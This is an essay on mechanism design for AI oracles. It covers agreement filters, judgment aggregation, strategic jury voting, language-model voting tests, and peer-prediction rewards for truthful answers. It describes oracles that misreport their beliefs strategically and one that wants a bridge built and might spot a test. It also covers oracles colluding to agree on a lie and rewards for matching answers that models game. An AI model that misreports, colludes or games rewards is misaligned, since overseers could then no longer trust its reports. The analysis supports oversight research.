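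The first row is the agreement filter. The last row may suit a bridge better, because a single warning reaches the engineers instead of producing silence. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, call this an extreme rule, since it picks the point nearest to one end of the line. They proved that the extreme rules for the two ends are both strategy-proof only if preferences are single-peaked. Moving the fixed votes therefore does not remove the condition that no oracle ranks silence last. Under the last rule, an oracle that ranks yes first, no second and silence last still has to guess what the others will report. If one reports "yes" and the other gives no answer, it should report "no", but if both report "yes", it should report "yes".

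If every oracle ranks silence last, the engineers could remove silence as an outcome and take a majority vote, which is strategy-proof when there are two outcomes. But they would lose the veto, and two false reports out of three would produce a false answer.

### When would an oracle rank silence last?

An oracle may rank silence last because it cares too little about being wrong. Suppose it values a true answer at 1, silence at 0 and a false answer at −L, and thinks the bridge is safe with probability p. On average, "yes" is worth p − L(1 − p) and "no" is worth (1 − p) − Lp. These values add up to 1 − L, so if L is at least 1, they cannot both be positive, and silence is never worse than both answers. An oracle that minds a false answer at least as much as it values a true one therefore meets the condition, however confident it is.

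If L is 0.2 and the oracle is 60 per cent confident that the bridge is safe, "yes" is worth 0.52 and "no" 0.28. The oracle ranks silence last, and will copy the others if it can predict them. If L is 9, the oracle prefers silence unless it is more than 90 per cent confident of an answer. Such an oracle would give the engineers fewer answers, but it would never need to guess what the others will report.

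This calculation assumes that the oracle relies on its own confidence and learns nothing from the others' reports. That matters a great deal for oracles whose goal is for the truth to be found.

### Questions with many answers

Now suppose the engineers ask for the heaviest load the bridge can bear and offer ten ranges of tonnage. Each oracle reports one range or "no answer". Its favourite is dominant if it prefers silence to every other answer:

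- If the others all report its favourite, it gets its favourite by agreeing.
- If the others all report some other answer, its favourite produces silence, which it prefers to that answer.
- If the others do not all give the same answer, the engineers see nothing whatever it reports.

The condition is also necessary. An oracle that prefers a second answer to silence should report that answer when all the others do, but report its favourite when all the others report the favourite. An oracle that ranks silence first can still report "no answer".

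So silence must be first or second in every oracle's ranking. With two answers, four of the six possible rankings qualify. With ten answers there are eleven outcomes, including silence, and only two in every eleven rankings qualify. This condition is therefore stricter for questions with many possible wrong answers, which are the ones Bostrom's argument favours.

An oracle that cares only whether the answer is exactly right can still meet it. At most one answer can be more than 50 per cent likely, so if L is at least 1, only the oracle's favourite answer can be worth more than silence. The problem arises with oracles that value near misses. Suppose A believes the limit is between 410 and 420 tonnes, but would rather the engineers saw "420 to 430" than nothing. Many engineers would feel the same. If A expects the others to report "420 to 430", it will report that too, instead of the range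 it believes.

Economists have studied this rule in other settings. *A characterization of unanimity with status quo* (Bandhu and Kumar, 2024) describes a rule that keeps a designated status quo unless everybody ranks the same alternative first. This rule is the agreement filter when the status quo is silence. *Strategy-proofness of the unanimity with status-quo rule over restricted domains* (Bandhu, Mondal and Pramanik, 2021) characterises all the sets of preferences for which the rule is strategy-proof. Its examples include climate and peace negotiations, in which the status quo is no agreement.

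We can also picture the rule as a star, with silence at the centre and each answer at the end of its own ray. A star is a tree, meaning a network without loops. Gabrielle Demange studied single-peaked preferences on trees in 1982. In the definition that Bhattacharya and Pramanik use, a preference is single-peaked on a tree if each option ranks below all the others on the path between it and the favourite. On a star, the path between any two answers passes through silence, so silence must rank above every answer except the favourite.

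*Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (Schummer and Vohra, 2001) studies rules for choosing a site on a road network when each person wants it as close as possible to a favourite spot. On a tree, a strategy-proof rule that can choose every point must act as a median with fixed votes along each path, and the medians on overlapping paths must be consistent with one another. The agreement filter has this structure, because on any path from one answer through silence to another, it is a median with fixed votes for silence. On a single loop, such as a clock face, the only strategy-proof rules that can choose every point are dictatorial.

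Trees can also help with near misses. *Generalized target functions on trees* (McMorris, Mulder and Powers, 2021) describes rules that use a fixed target point. Each rule finds the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the reports, then picks the point in it nearest to the target. On a star with silence as the target, this is the same as the agreement filter. But the engineers could use a tree with more levels, in which silence branches into "400 to 500 tonnes", "500 to 600 tonnes" and so on, and each of these branches into ranges of ten tonnes. If one oracle reports "410 to 420" and another "420 to 430", the engineers see "400 to 500", the most precise statement that both reports support.

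This rule is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked on the larger tree. If an oracle misreports its favourite, the outcome it would have got by reporting honestly lies on the path from its favourite to the new outcome, so it can't gain by misreporting. The condition is also easier to accept, since it requires an oracle to prefer a vague truth to a precise falsehood. Oracle A, for example, must prefer "400 to 500" to "420 to 430", and silence to "500 to 600". The remedy is incomplete because oracles that report 499 and 501 tonnes still produce silence.

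Oracles could also report probabilities. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules (2024)* considers participants who want the group's probabilities to reflect their own. With only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, each report is one number between 0 and 1, and taking the median of the reports is strategy-proof. For three or more possibilities, an earlier theorem by Lin Zhou rules out any satisfactory strategy-proof rule.

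### Strategy-proof does not mean truthful

Under the condition on silence, each oracle can report its favourite outcome without guessing what the others will do, but that outcome need not be the true answer. Suppose oracle A wants the bridge built and ranks "yes" above silence and silence above "no", whatever the facts. Then "yes" is its dominant report even for a bridge it expects to collapse. If all three oracles have this ranking, the engineers will see "yes" for every bridge, even though no oracle has misreported its preferences.

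Dictatorial rules have the same defect. If the engineers always accept A's answer, A has no reason to misreport which answer it wants them to accept. But that answer is true only if A wants them to accept the truth.

The two cases differ in what counts as an honest report. Vlek explains that defining manipulation in a game form requires adding a function that gives the honest report for each preference. The engineers instead need a function that gives the honest report for each belief. The two functions give the same report only if an oracle's preferences follow its beliefs in the right way.

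| What the oracle wants | Ranking if it believes the bridge safe | Ranking if it believes the bridge unsafe | Dominant report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth shown, or else nothing | yes, silence, no | no, silence, yes | what it believes |
| The bridge built | yes, silence, no | yes, silence, no | "yes" |
| An answer shown, preferably the true one | yes, no, silence | no, yes, silence | none |
| Nothing shown | silence first | silence first | "no answer" |

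The first two oracles have the same ranking whenever they believe the bridge is safe, so the engineers cannot tell them apart by asking about safe bridges. The engineers would need to ask about a bridge they already know is unsafe, and the second oracle might recognise that as a test.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, make the same distinction for people. Suppose a committee must decide whether carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, and taxes on emissions will rise if it decides they do. A member who owns an oil company may believe the claim and still want the committee to reject it. Dietrich and List point out that whether people want a group to accept what they themselves believe is an empirical question. The same is true of an oracle, and no choice of voting rule can settle the question.

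### Several connected claims

Even if every oracle wants the engineers to share its beliefs, an oracle may do better by answering dishonestly when the engineers ask for reasons as well as a verdict. Let p be "the steel will last" and q be "the foundations will hold". The engineers ask three oracles about p, q and "p and q", and take a majority vote on each claim.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
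| Oracle A | yes | yes | yes |
| Oracle B | yes | no | no |
| Oracle C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority is inconsistent even though each oracle is consistent, which is a version of the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory (2014)* illustrates the dilemma with a court whose three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. Legal scholars described the problem in 1986, and Christian List and Philip Pettit first treated it mathematically in 2002.

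List and Pettit asked which rules avoid the inconsistency if the same rule decides all three claims. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) explain in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* that there are two kinds. One always gives the same verdict. The other accepts a claim if every member of some fixed group accepts it, and rejects it otherwise. The group may have one member, who is then a dictator, or may include everybody. Filmus and colleagues proved that a rule that is consistent in nearly all cases must be close to a rule of one of these kinds.

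The agreement filter resembles the version in which the group includes everybody, except that when the oracles disagree about a claim, it shows nothing instead of rejecting the claim. In the table, it shows nothing for any of the three claims. If the engineers had asked only B and C, they would have seen "no" for "p and q" and nothing for p or for q, so they would have learned that something was wrong with the bridge but not what it was.

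Another response is to vote only on p and q and derive the verdict from the results. In the table, the majority accepts both, so the engineers conclude that the steel and the foundations are sound. Oracle C believes this conclusion is false. If C cares mainly about the verdict, it can lie about the foundations by reporting "no" on q, although it believes q. Only A then supports q, so the majority rejects it and the engineers reach the verdict that C thinks is correct.

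Dietrich and List call such participants outcome-oriented. If all three oracles are outcome-oriented, a dominant strategy for each is to report "yes" on both p and q if it accepts the verdict and "no" on both if it rejects it. The engineers then get the same verdict as from a direct vote on "p and q", but the reasons are misleading because the majority vote rejects p, although two of the three oracles believe it. If the oracles care only about getting the reasons right, voting on p and q separately is strategy-proof.

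Dietrich and List then proved a theorem for judgments that closely parallels the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It says that only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions:

- The claims are closely connected. From any claim or its negation, a chain of logical steps leads to any other, with the help of further claims on the list.
- Each participant may submit any consistent set of judgments that answers "yes" or "no" to every claim.
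- The group's judgments are always consistent too, and answer every claim.
- Every claim that could be either true or false is accepted for some combinations of reports and not for others.
- The rule is strategy-proof for participants who want the group's judgments to match their own. Such a participant never prefers one set of group judgments to another that agrees with its own on all the same claims and perhaps more.

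For a single claim, the last condition means that a participant likes its own answer best, no judgment second and the opposite answer least. This is the same ranking, with silence in the middle, that gave an oracle a dominant report under the simple filter.

The claims p, q and "p and q" do not meet the first condition by themselves, which is why List and Pettit found rules other than dictatorship. The theorem applies if the oracles also vote on whether the bridge is safe, and on the rule that it is safe if and only if p and q are both true. That rule may well be in doubt, since a bridge with good steel and foundations could still fail in a high wind.

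Suppose A thinks that the steel will fail, the foundations will hold, the bridge is unsafe and the rule is correct. B thinks that the steel and foundations are sound but that wind makes the bridge unsafe, so it rejects the rule. If the group rejects every claim that the two do not both accept, it concludes that the steel will fail, the foundations will hold, the bridge is unsafe and the rule is false. But failing steel and an unsafe bridge are what the rule predicts, so these judgments are inconsistent. (This reads "if and only if" as saying merely that both sides are true or both are false. Dietrich and List note that their impossibility result does not apply if the rule is instead about what would happen in other circumstances.)

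The theorem does not apply to the agreement filter because the filter does not answer every claim. In this example, it shows that the foundations will hold and the bridge is unsafe, and leaves the other two claims open. If each oracle is consistent, the filter can never show an inconsistent set of answers, because every oracle accepts everything the filter shows.

Consistency does not always require unanimity. Dietrich and List give the smallest majority that guarantees it for n participants. This depends on z, the size of the largest set of claims and negations that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one member is removed. A rule that requires m votes for any answer is always consistent if and only if m is greater than n − n/z. For p, q and "p and q", the largest such set is p, q and the negation of "p and q", so z is 3. Three oracles must therefore be unanimous, but with ten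 oracles, seven votes are enough.

Dietrich and List also proved that, when participants want the group to share their judgments, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it decides each claim from the reports on that claim alone, and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. The engineers should therefore apply the filter to each claim separately. Suppose the filter instead shows answers only when the oracles match on all of them. A believes the steel is at fault, B believes the foundations are, and both want the engineers to know that the bridge has a fault. If B can predict A's report, it will also blame the steel so that their answers pass the filter. The engineers will then see a unanimous explanation that B does not believe.

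## Do oracles that want the truth found report what they believe?

An oracle that wants the engineers to learn the truth may still report something it does not believe, because the other oracles' reports are evidence too. If A, B and C have each examined the bridge separately, A would sometimes change its mind if it saw B's and C's reports. It can't see them, but it can work out what B and C must have reported for its own report to matter.

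Voting theorists call a voter pivotal when the other votes leave the result up to that voter. A vote affects the result only when the voter is pivotal, so a voter who cares only about the result should cast whichever vote is best in that case. Being pivotal is informative because it happens only when the others have voted in certain ways.

### Voting against your own evidence

The classical argument that a majority is more likely to be right than an individual assumes that people vote for whichever alternative seems better to them. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) presented a model in which voting this way is not an equilibrium, even though all the voters want the better alternative to win.

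*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a community voting on restrictions during an epidemic. The risk is either high or low, and everyone wants restrictions only if it is high. Each voter receives one private piece of evidence, called a signal. When the risk is high, 90 per cent of signals are "high", but when it is low, 60 per cent still are.

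Suppose three voters decide by majority, and high and low risk are equally likely beforehand. A voter with a "high" signal thinks the risk is high with probability 0.6. If the other two vote according to their signals, this voter is pivotal only when exactly one of them has a "low" signal. "Low" signals are rare when the risk is high, so the probability of high risk in that case falls to 0.36. The voter should therefore vote against restrictions, despite having evidence for them. With 21 voters, a pivotal voter with a "high" signal should put the odds of high risk at about 1 to 12,000.

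### When "no" is the default

Now suppose the engineers see "yes, the bridge is safe" only if all three oracles report "yes", and see "no" otherwise. Safe and unsafe bridges are equally common. Each oracle's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the bridge is safe, and the oracles' mistakes are independent. All three oracles want the engineers to see the right answer, and consider a false "yes" and a false "no" equally bad.

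Oracle A has a "no" signal and expects B and C to report their signals. If either of them reports "no", the engineers see "no" whatever A does, so A's report matters only if B and C both report "yes". In that case there are two "yes" signals and one "no" signal. The "no" cancels one "yes", leaving a single "yes" signal, so the bridge is 80 per cent likely to be safe and A should report "yes".

But the oracles can't all do this every time. If B and C always reported "yes", A would learn nothing from their reports and should then report its "no" signal. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) finds the equilibrium for juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. A juror with a "guilty" signal votes to convict, and a juror with an "innocent" signal also votes to convict with some probability σ.

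Let n be the number of jurors and p the accuracy of their signals, and suppose jurors want to convict if the probability of guilt is above q. A juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability G = p + (1 − p)σ, and an innocent one with probability I = (1 − p) + pσ. A juror with an "innocent" signal will mix the two votes only if they are equally good, which requires

(I/G)ⁿ⁻¹ = K, where K = (1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp).

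For the three oracles, p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, so K is 1/4 and σ is 2/7. An oracle with a "no" signal reports "yes" about 29 per cent of the time. The table compares this equilibrium with what would happen if every oracle reported its signal.

| Number of oracles | Unsafe bridges shown as "yes": honest | Unsafe bridges shown as "yes": equilibrium | Safe bridges shown as "no": honest | Safe bridges shown as "no": equilibrium |
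|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 48.8% | 37.0% |
| 12 | 4 in a billion | 13.9% | 93.1% | 37.2% |
| Limit as the number grows | 0% | 15.7% | 100% | 37.0% |

As the jury grows, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant approaches K to the power p/(2p − 1), and the probability of acquitting a guilty one approaches 1 minus K to the power (1 − p)/(2p − 1), so neither error disappears. If the jurors want to convict only when they are more than 90 per cent sure, these limits are 0.8 per cent and 69.7 per cent.

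The oracles' false reports serve their shared aim. With three oracles, the engineers get a wrong answer for 22.4 per cent of bridges, compared with 24.8 per cent if the oracles were honest, because honest oracles would fail to agree on "yes" for nearly half of all safe bridges. But false reports make a unanimous "yes" less reliable, lowering the chance that the bridge is safe from 98.5 per cent with honest oracles to 88.9 per cent in equilibrium. The engineers would do better with a majority vote. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, because an oracle's answer changes the result only when the other two disagree and cancel out, and only 10.4 per cent of answers are wrong.

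Later work suggests that unanimity is not always this bad. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, discuss a 2001 result by Duggan and Martinelli, who let signals vary in strength. Large unanimous juries then almost always reach the right verdict if jurors can receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence. For example, an oracle that found a crack right through a main girder would report "no" whatever it expected the others to report. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, by contrast, no single signal can outweigh eleven votes to convict. Di Tillio and colleagues also cite their companion paper, which finds that the bad outcome depends on unstable equilibria.

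### When disagreement gives silence

The agreement filter shows no answer when the oracles disagree, and this changes A's calculation. Suppose A has a "yes" signal, and B and C report their signals.

| B and C report | Probability | If A reports "yes" | If A reports "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both "yes" | 52% | "yes" appears, and is 98.5% likely to be right | silence |
| both "no" | 16% | silence | "no" appears, and is 80% likely to be right |
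| one of each | 32% | silence | silence |

For an oracle with a "yes" signal, reporting "yes" shows the engineers a right answer with probability 0.512 and a wrong one with probability 0.008. Reporting "no" lowers the chance of a right answer to 0.128 and raises the chance of a wrong one to 0.032. The same holds in reverse for an oracle with a "no" signal, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

An oracle with a "no" signal still has some reason to report "yes", because if the other two both report "yes", that answer is 80 per cent likely to be right. But the other two are more than three times as likely to both report "no", and under the filter "no" then appears only if the oracle reports it too. When "no" was the default, the engineers would have seen "no" in that case anyway, so the oracle had nothing to lose by reporting "yes".

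The filter also makes cautious oracles more willing to answer. Suppose, as before, that a true answer is worth 1 to an oracle, silence 0 and a false answer −L. If L is 9, an oracle that is 80 per cent confident would rather stay silent than have its answer shown unchecked. But under the filter, its answer appears only if two other oracles agree, and the answer is then 98.5 per cent likely to be right. If the others are honest, the oracle does better by reporting "yes" than "no answer" as long as L is below 64.

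### What makes honest reporting fail

This result is weaker than saying that each oracle has a dominant report, because it depends on what the others do. Suppose L is 9 and A, with a "yes" signal, suspects that B and C report "yes" for every bridge. Their agreement then gives A no evidence, and showing "yes" is worth 0.8 − 9 × 0.2, or −1. A should block it by reporting "no", even though its own evidence favors "yes".

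Other equilibria can also exist. If the engineers allow "no answer" and every oracle always gives it, no oracle can change the outcome alone, and the engineers never learn anything. The oracles have the same aim and would all prefer the honest equilibrium, but the filter does not ensure that they reach it.

Errors of very unequal severity are a more practical worry. A bridge collapse is far worse than an unnecessary refusal to open a bridge. Suppose a false "no" is worth −1 to the oracles and a false "yes" −100. For an oracle with a "yes" signal, reporting "yes" to honest partners is worth 0.512 − 100 × 0.008, or −0.288. Reporting "no" is worth 0.128 − 0.032, or 0.096, so the oracle should report "no". With these signals, honesty stops being an equilibrium once a false "yes" is more than 52 times as bad as a false "no". The engineers may well hold such values, but they would get more information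 from oracles that care equally about both errors and leave people to weigh the consequences.

A further problem arises if nearly all bridges are safe. Suppose 95 per cent are. An oracle with a "no" signal still thinks the bridge is 83 per cent likely to be safe, so it reports "yes". Every oracle therefore reports "yes" for every bridge, and this is an equilibrium if a false answer is as bad as a true one is good. Every oracle reports what it believes, but the engineers learn nothing new from their agreement. Han and colleagues distinguish between informative voting, which follows the voter's signal, and sincere voting, which follows the voter's overall belief. When one alternative is much more likely from the start, voters pass on their evidence only if they vote informatively.

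All these calculations assume that the oracles share an aim and that their signals are independent. If B and C got their "yes" signals from the same handbook, A should give their agreement much less weight.

### Hung juries and talking first

In many courts, a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial, which is something like silence, and prosecutors may try the case again. Coughlan added this possibility to the jury model in a 1997 working paper, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, published in revised form in 2000. He found general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and showed that under those conditions unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

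Suppose the engineers respond to silence by asking three new oracles with fresh evidence, and repeat this until all three in a group agree. If all the oracles are honest, only 1.5 per cent of the final answers are wrong, compared with 3.3 per cent for an honest majority vote among seven, and the engineers need about six oracles on average. The new oracles need new evidence because resetting the old ones and asking them again would probably repeat the disagreement.

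Kojima and Takagi (2010), in *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, found that Coughlan's result is fragile. If jurors know that earlier juries failed to agree, informative voting is not an equilibrium under any voting rule, unless signals are equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants.

Unequal accuracy makes disagreement informative. Suppose oracles recognise 90 per cent of safe bridges but only 60 per cent of unsafe ones. Three honest oracles will disagree about 27 per cent of safe bridges and 72 per cent of unsafe ones, so silence is evidence that a bridge is unsafe. After two silences, an oracle should report "no" even with a "yes" signal, if this is the last attempt and a false answer is as bad as a true one is good. The engineers should therefore not tell new oracles about earlier silences.

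Coughlan's other remedy was to let jurors talk before they vote. Jurors who want the same verdict can then share their evidence, and no longer have to guess what the others know by supposing that their own vote is decisive. But a unanimity rule may not encourage such talk. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that it "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

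Bostrom's barriers between oracles are also meant to prevent talking, since oracles that can exchange messages can agree on a lie. A poll would be a more limited form of communication. Han and colleagues propose a scheme in which everyone votes, sees only the totals, and votes again, with only the second vote counting. Voters whose preference depends on the facts can follow their signals in the first round and their updated beliefs in the second. This is close to an equilibrium in large groups, even when some voters want the same alternative whatever the facts are.

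The second round would be misleading for an agreement filter, though. If two oracles report "yes" and one reports "no" in the first round, all three may report "yes" in the second after seeing the totals. The engineers would see a unanimous answer even though the evidence was split, and would learn more from the first-round totals.

### Do people and AI models reason this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars they had been given. In one jar 70% of the balls were red, and in the other 70% were blue. Each person privately saw one ball, and then the group voted, either by majority or under a rule that required unanimity for one of the two verdicts. Some groups held a straw poll before the vote.

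Under unanimity without a poll, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium predicts that people whose ball points to "innocent" will vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six. The observed rates were about 36 and 48 per cent, so many people voted against their own evidence, and they did so more often in the larger groups, as the theory predicts.

The theory did worse at predicting group decisions, since unanimity produced fewer wrong convictions than majority rule. This may be partly because small changes in how people vote have a large effect on unanimous verdicts. If six jurors vote to convict 65 per cent of the time when their signals are "innocent", they convict 19 per cent of innocent defendants. At 48 per cent, they convict under 7 per cent. Unanimity therefore keeps much of its protection against wrong convictions when jurors only partly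 follow the strategic argument.

Han and colleagues ran a related test with two language models current in early 2025, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Forty copies of one model voted by majority on whether to hire a job candidate. Thirty-two wanted to hire only a qualified candidate, five always wanted to hire, and three never did. Each copy received a signal, which was a good or bad impression of the candidate. In the harder setting, 80 per cent of impressions were good if the candidate was qualified, and 60 per cent if not. If the copies simply followed their impressions, the group would hire almost everyone and be right about half the time.

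In a single vote, the GPT-4o groups were right in 50 per cent of 50 trials and the DeepSeek R1 groups in 56 per cent. When a poll came first, the DeepSeek R1 groups were right in 88 per cent and the GPT-4o groups in 48 per cent. When good impressions were equally reliable for both kinds of candidate, both models were right every time, with or without a poll. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, could evidently learn from the others' votes when it saw the totals. But its score in the single vote suggests it made little use of the pivotal argument, which requires working out what the others' votes would have to be for its own to decide the result.

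## Can rewards make oracles answer truthfully when nobody can check them?

So far the engineers have taken the oracles' preferences as given and chosen only the rule that turns reports into an outcome. But developers also train AI systems with rewards. Each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When nobody can check which answers are correct, the engineers can only reward each oracle according to what the other oracles report, using rules known as peer prediction.

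Gibbard's theorem does not rule out using rewards to get truthful answers, because it concerns rules that must work for participants with any preferences. Peer prediction assumes that every participant wants as much reward as possible, so it gives an oracle that wants something else no incentive to answer truthfully.

### Paying for matching answers

The simplest rule gives an oracle a reward of 1 if its report matches that of another oracle chosen at random, and 0 if not. Suppose half of all bridges are safe, and an oracle finds evidence for "yes, the bridge is safe" with probability 0.9 if the bridge is safe and 0.5 if it isn't. Otherwise it finds evidence for "no", which happens for 10 per cent of safe bridges and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. An oracle that finds evidence for "no" is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent, sure that the bridge is unsafe.

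Suppose oracle A has found evidence for "no". The probability that B has found evidence for "yes" is then 1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.5, or 57 per cent. If B reports its evidence, A will match B 57 per cent of the time by reporting "yes" and 43 per cent by reporting "no". So A reports "yes", although its evidence implies that this is probably false. The engineers learn nothing if every oracle reports "yes" for every bridge, but each oracle then earns 1 every time, compared with 0.66 on average if all are honest.

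Similarly, developers can train a language model without having the correct answers by asking it the same question many times and rewarding each response that matches the most common answer. According to a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried the reward on several small models, and only those with extra mathematical training improved. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. In a test in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model trained on 64 questions with ten options each mostly settled on the same letter for all of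 them.

Agreement can still be a useful reward for a model that is usually right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares majority rewards with rewards for correct answers and finds no difference in accuracy on the training questions for the first 15 steps. But under majority rewards, the gap between reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, so a growing share of the reward came from wrong majorities.

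### Scoring a forecast

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better rule called peer prediction. It treats A's report as a forecast of B's. B will report "yes" with probability 0.757 if A has evidence for "yes", and 0.567 if A has evidence for "no". The engineers look up the forecast that goes with A's report, then score it against B's report.

They need a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the true probability. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, use the Brier rule as an example. If the forecast gave probability q to the report that B then made, A earns

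2q − q² − (1 − q)².

Suppose A reports "no" and B reports "yes". A's forecast gave "yes" a probability of 0.567, so A earns 1.133 − 0.321 − 0.188, or 0.624. The other three payments are calculated the same way.

| | B reports "yes" | B reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A reports "yes" | 0.882 | −0.147 |
| A reports "no" | 0.624 | 0.358 |

When A's evidence favors "no", A assigns a probability of 0.567 to B reporting "yes". A's expected reward for reporting "no" is then 0.567 × 0.624 + 0.433 × 0.358 = 0.509, and its expected reward for reporting "yes" is 0.567 × 0.882 − 0.433 × 0.147 = 0.436. So A reports "no", even though B is more likely to report "yes". When A's evidence favors "yes", its expected reward is 0.632 for reporting "yes" and 0.560 for reporting "no".

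Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but reporting "no" is not a dominant strategy for an oracle with evidence for "no". If B reports "yes" for every bridge, the table shows that A earns the most by doing the same. Always reporting "yes" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it earns each oracle 0.882, compared with an average of 0.595 for honesty. Kong and colleagues showed that, for yes-or-no questions, carefully choosing the scoring rule and slightly changing the rewards can make honesty earn more than any other equilibrium.

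Their version and the original both require the engineers to know how likely each kind of evidence is. They couldn't fill in the table without the figures 0.9 and 0.5. They may have no good estimate of such figures for a question that nobody can answer.

People don't always respond to these payments as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took little effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

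### Asking for predictions as well

In 2004 the behavioural economist Dražen Prelec published a rule that doesn't require the questioner to know these probabilities. Under his Bayesian truth serum, each participant gives an answer and also predicts what share of participants will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the formula. A participant who answers k and predicts shares y₁, y₂ and so on earns

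log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of participants who answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the participants predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose very many honest oracles examine each bridge. Those with evidence for "yes" predict that 24 per cent of the oracles will report "no", and those with evidence for "no" predict that 43 per cent will.

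| | Share reporting "no" | Geometric mean of predictions for "no" | Answer score for "no" | Answer score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge unsafe | 50% | 32% | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| Bridge safe | 10% | 26% | −0.95 | 0.20 |

An oracle with evidence for "no" puts the probability that the bridge is unsafe at 5/6. Its expected reward is 5/6 × 0.43 − 1/6 × 0.95, or 0.20, for answering "no" and −0.19 for answering "yes". The rule works because many of the other oracles lack this evidence, so an oracle that has it expects the others to underestimate how common "no" answers will be.

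Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out two weaknesses in Prelec's guarantee. It needs a very large number of participants, and it shows only that no other equilibrium rewards participants more than honesty does, so some may reward them equally. The first weakness matters for Bostrom's proposal, which involves only several oracles. A later version, the robust Bayesian truth serum, makes honesty an equilibrium for as few as three participants on yes-or-no questions, but other equilibria can still give higher rewards.

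### Comparing reports across many questions

If the oracles answer many similar questions, the engineers can estimate how often two oracles would agree by chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this idea in 2013 in a rule for yes-or-no questions. It pays A for matching B on the same question, and subtracts the rate at which their reports match on unrelated questions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, write the payment as

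(1 if A and B match, otherwise 0) − Σₛ F_A(s)F_B(s),

where F_A(s) is the share of A's reports on other questions that are s, and F_B(s) is the same for B.

Two honest oracles agree on 66 per cent of bridges. Each reports "yes" 70 per cent of the time, so their reports on unrelated bridges match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. They earn the difference, 0.08 per bridge. If both always report "yes", their reports match every time on both the same bridge and unrelated ones, so they earn nothing.

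Each honest report also has a positive expected reward. When A's evidence points to "no", answering "no" matches B's report on the same bridge 43 per cent of the time and B's report on another bridge 30 per cent of the time, so the expected reward is 0.43 − 0.30, or 0.13. Answering "yes" instead has an expected reward of 0.57 − 0.70, or −0.13.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) explains that this rule requires that when one participant sees evidence for "yes", another is more likely to see it too. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to questions with more than two answers by counting two reports as agreeing if their answers occur together more often than chance would predict. No equilibrium then pays more than honest reporting, which pays strictly more than ignoring the evidence. The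 engineers must know which pairs of answers meet this condition, or learn this from reports on many questions.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) quotes a theorem that honesty is strictly best under this rule if no two answers go together with exactly the same set of answers. If the engineers ask for the load limit in tonnes, "410 to 420" and "420 to 430" might well go together with the same set, and an oracle would then lose nothing by reporting one in place of the other.

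Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, gave a general explanation of why such rules work. They proposed paying each participant for the mutual information between its reports and another participant's, meaning how much one set of reports reveals about the other. One of their measures is

Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|,

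where P(x, y) is the probability that A reports x and B reports y, and the sum covers all pairs of reports. For two honest oracles, both report "yes" with probability 0.53, compared with 0.49 if their reports were unrelated. The other three pairs also differ by 0.04, so the total is 0.16, exactly twice the payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

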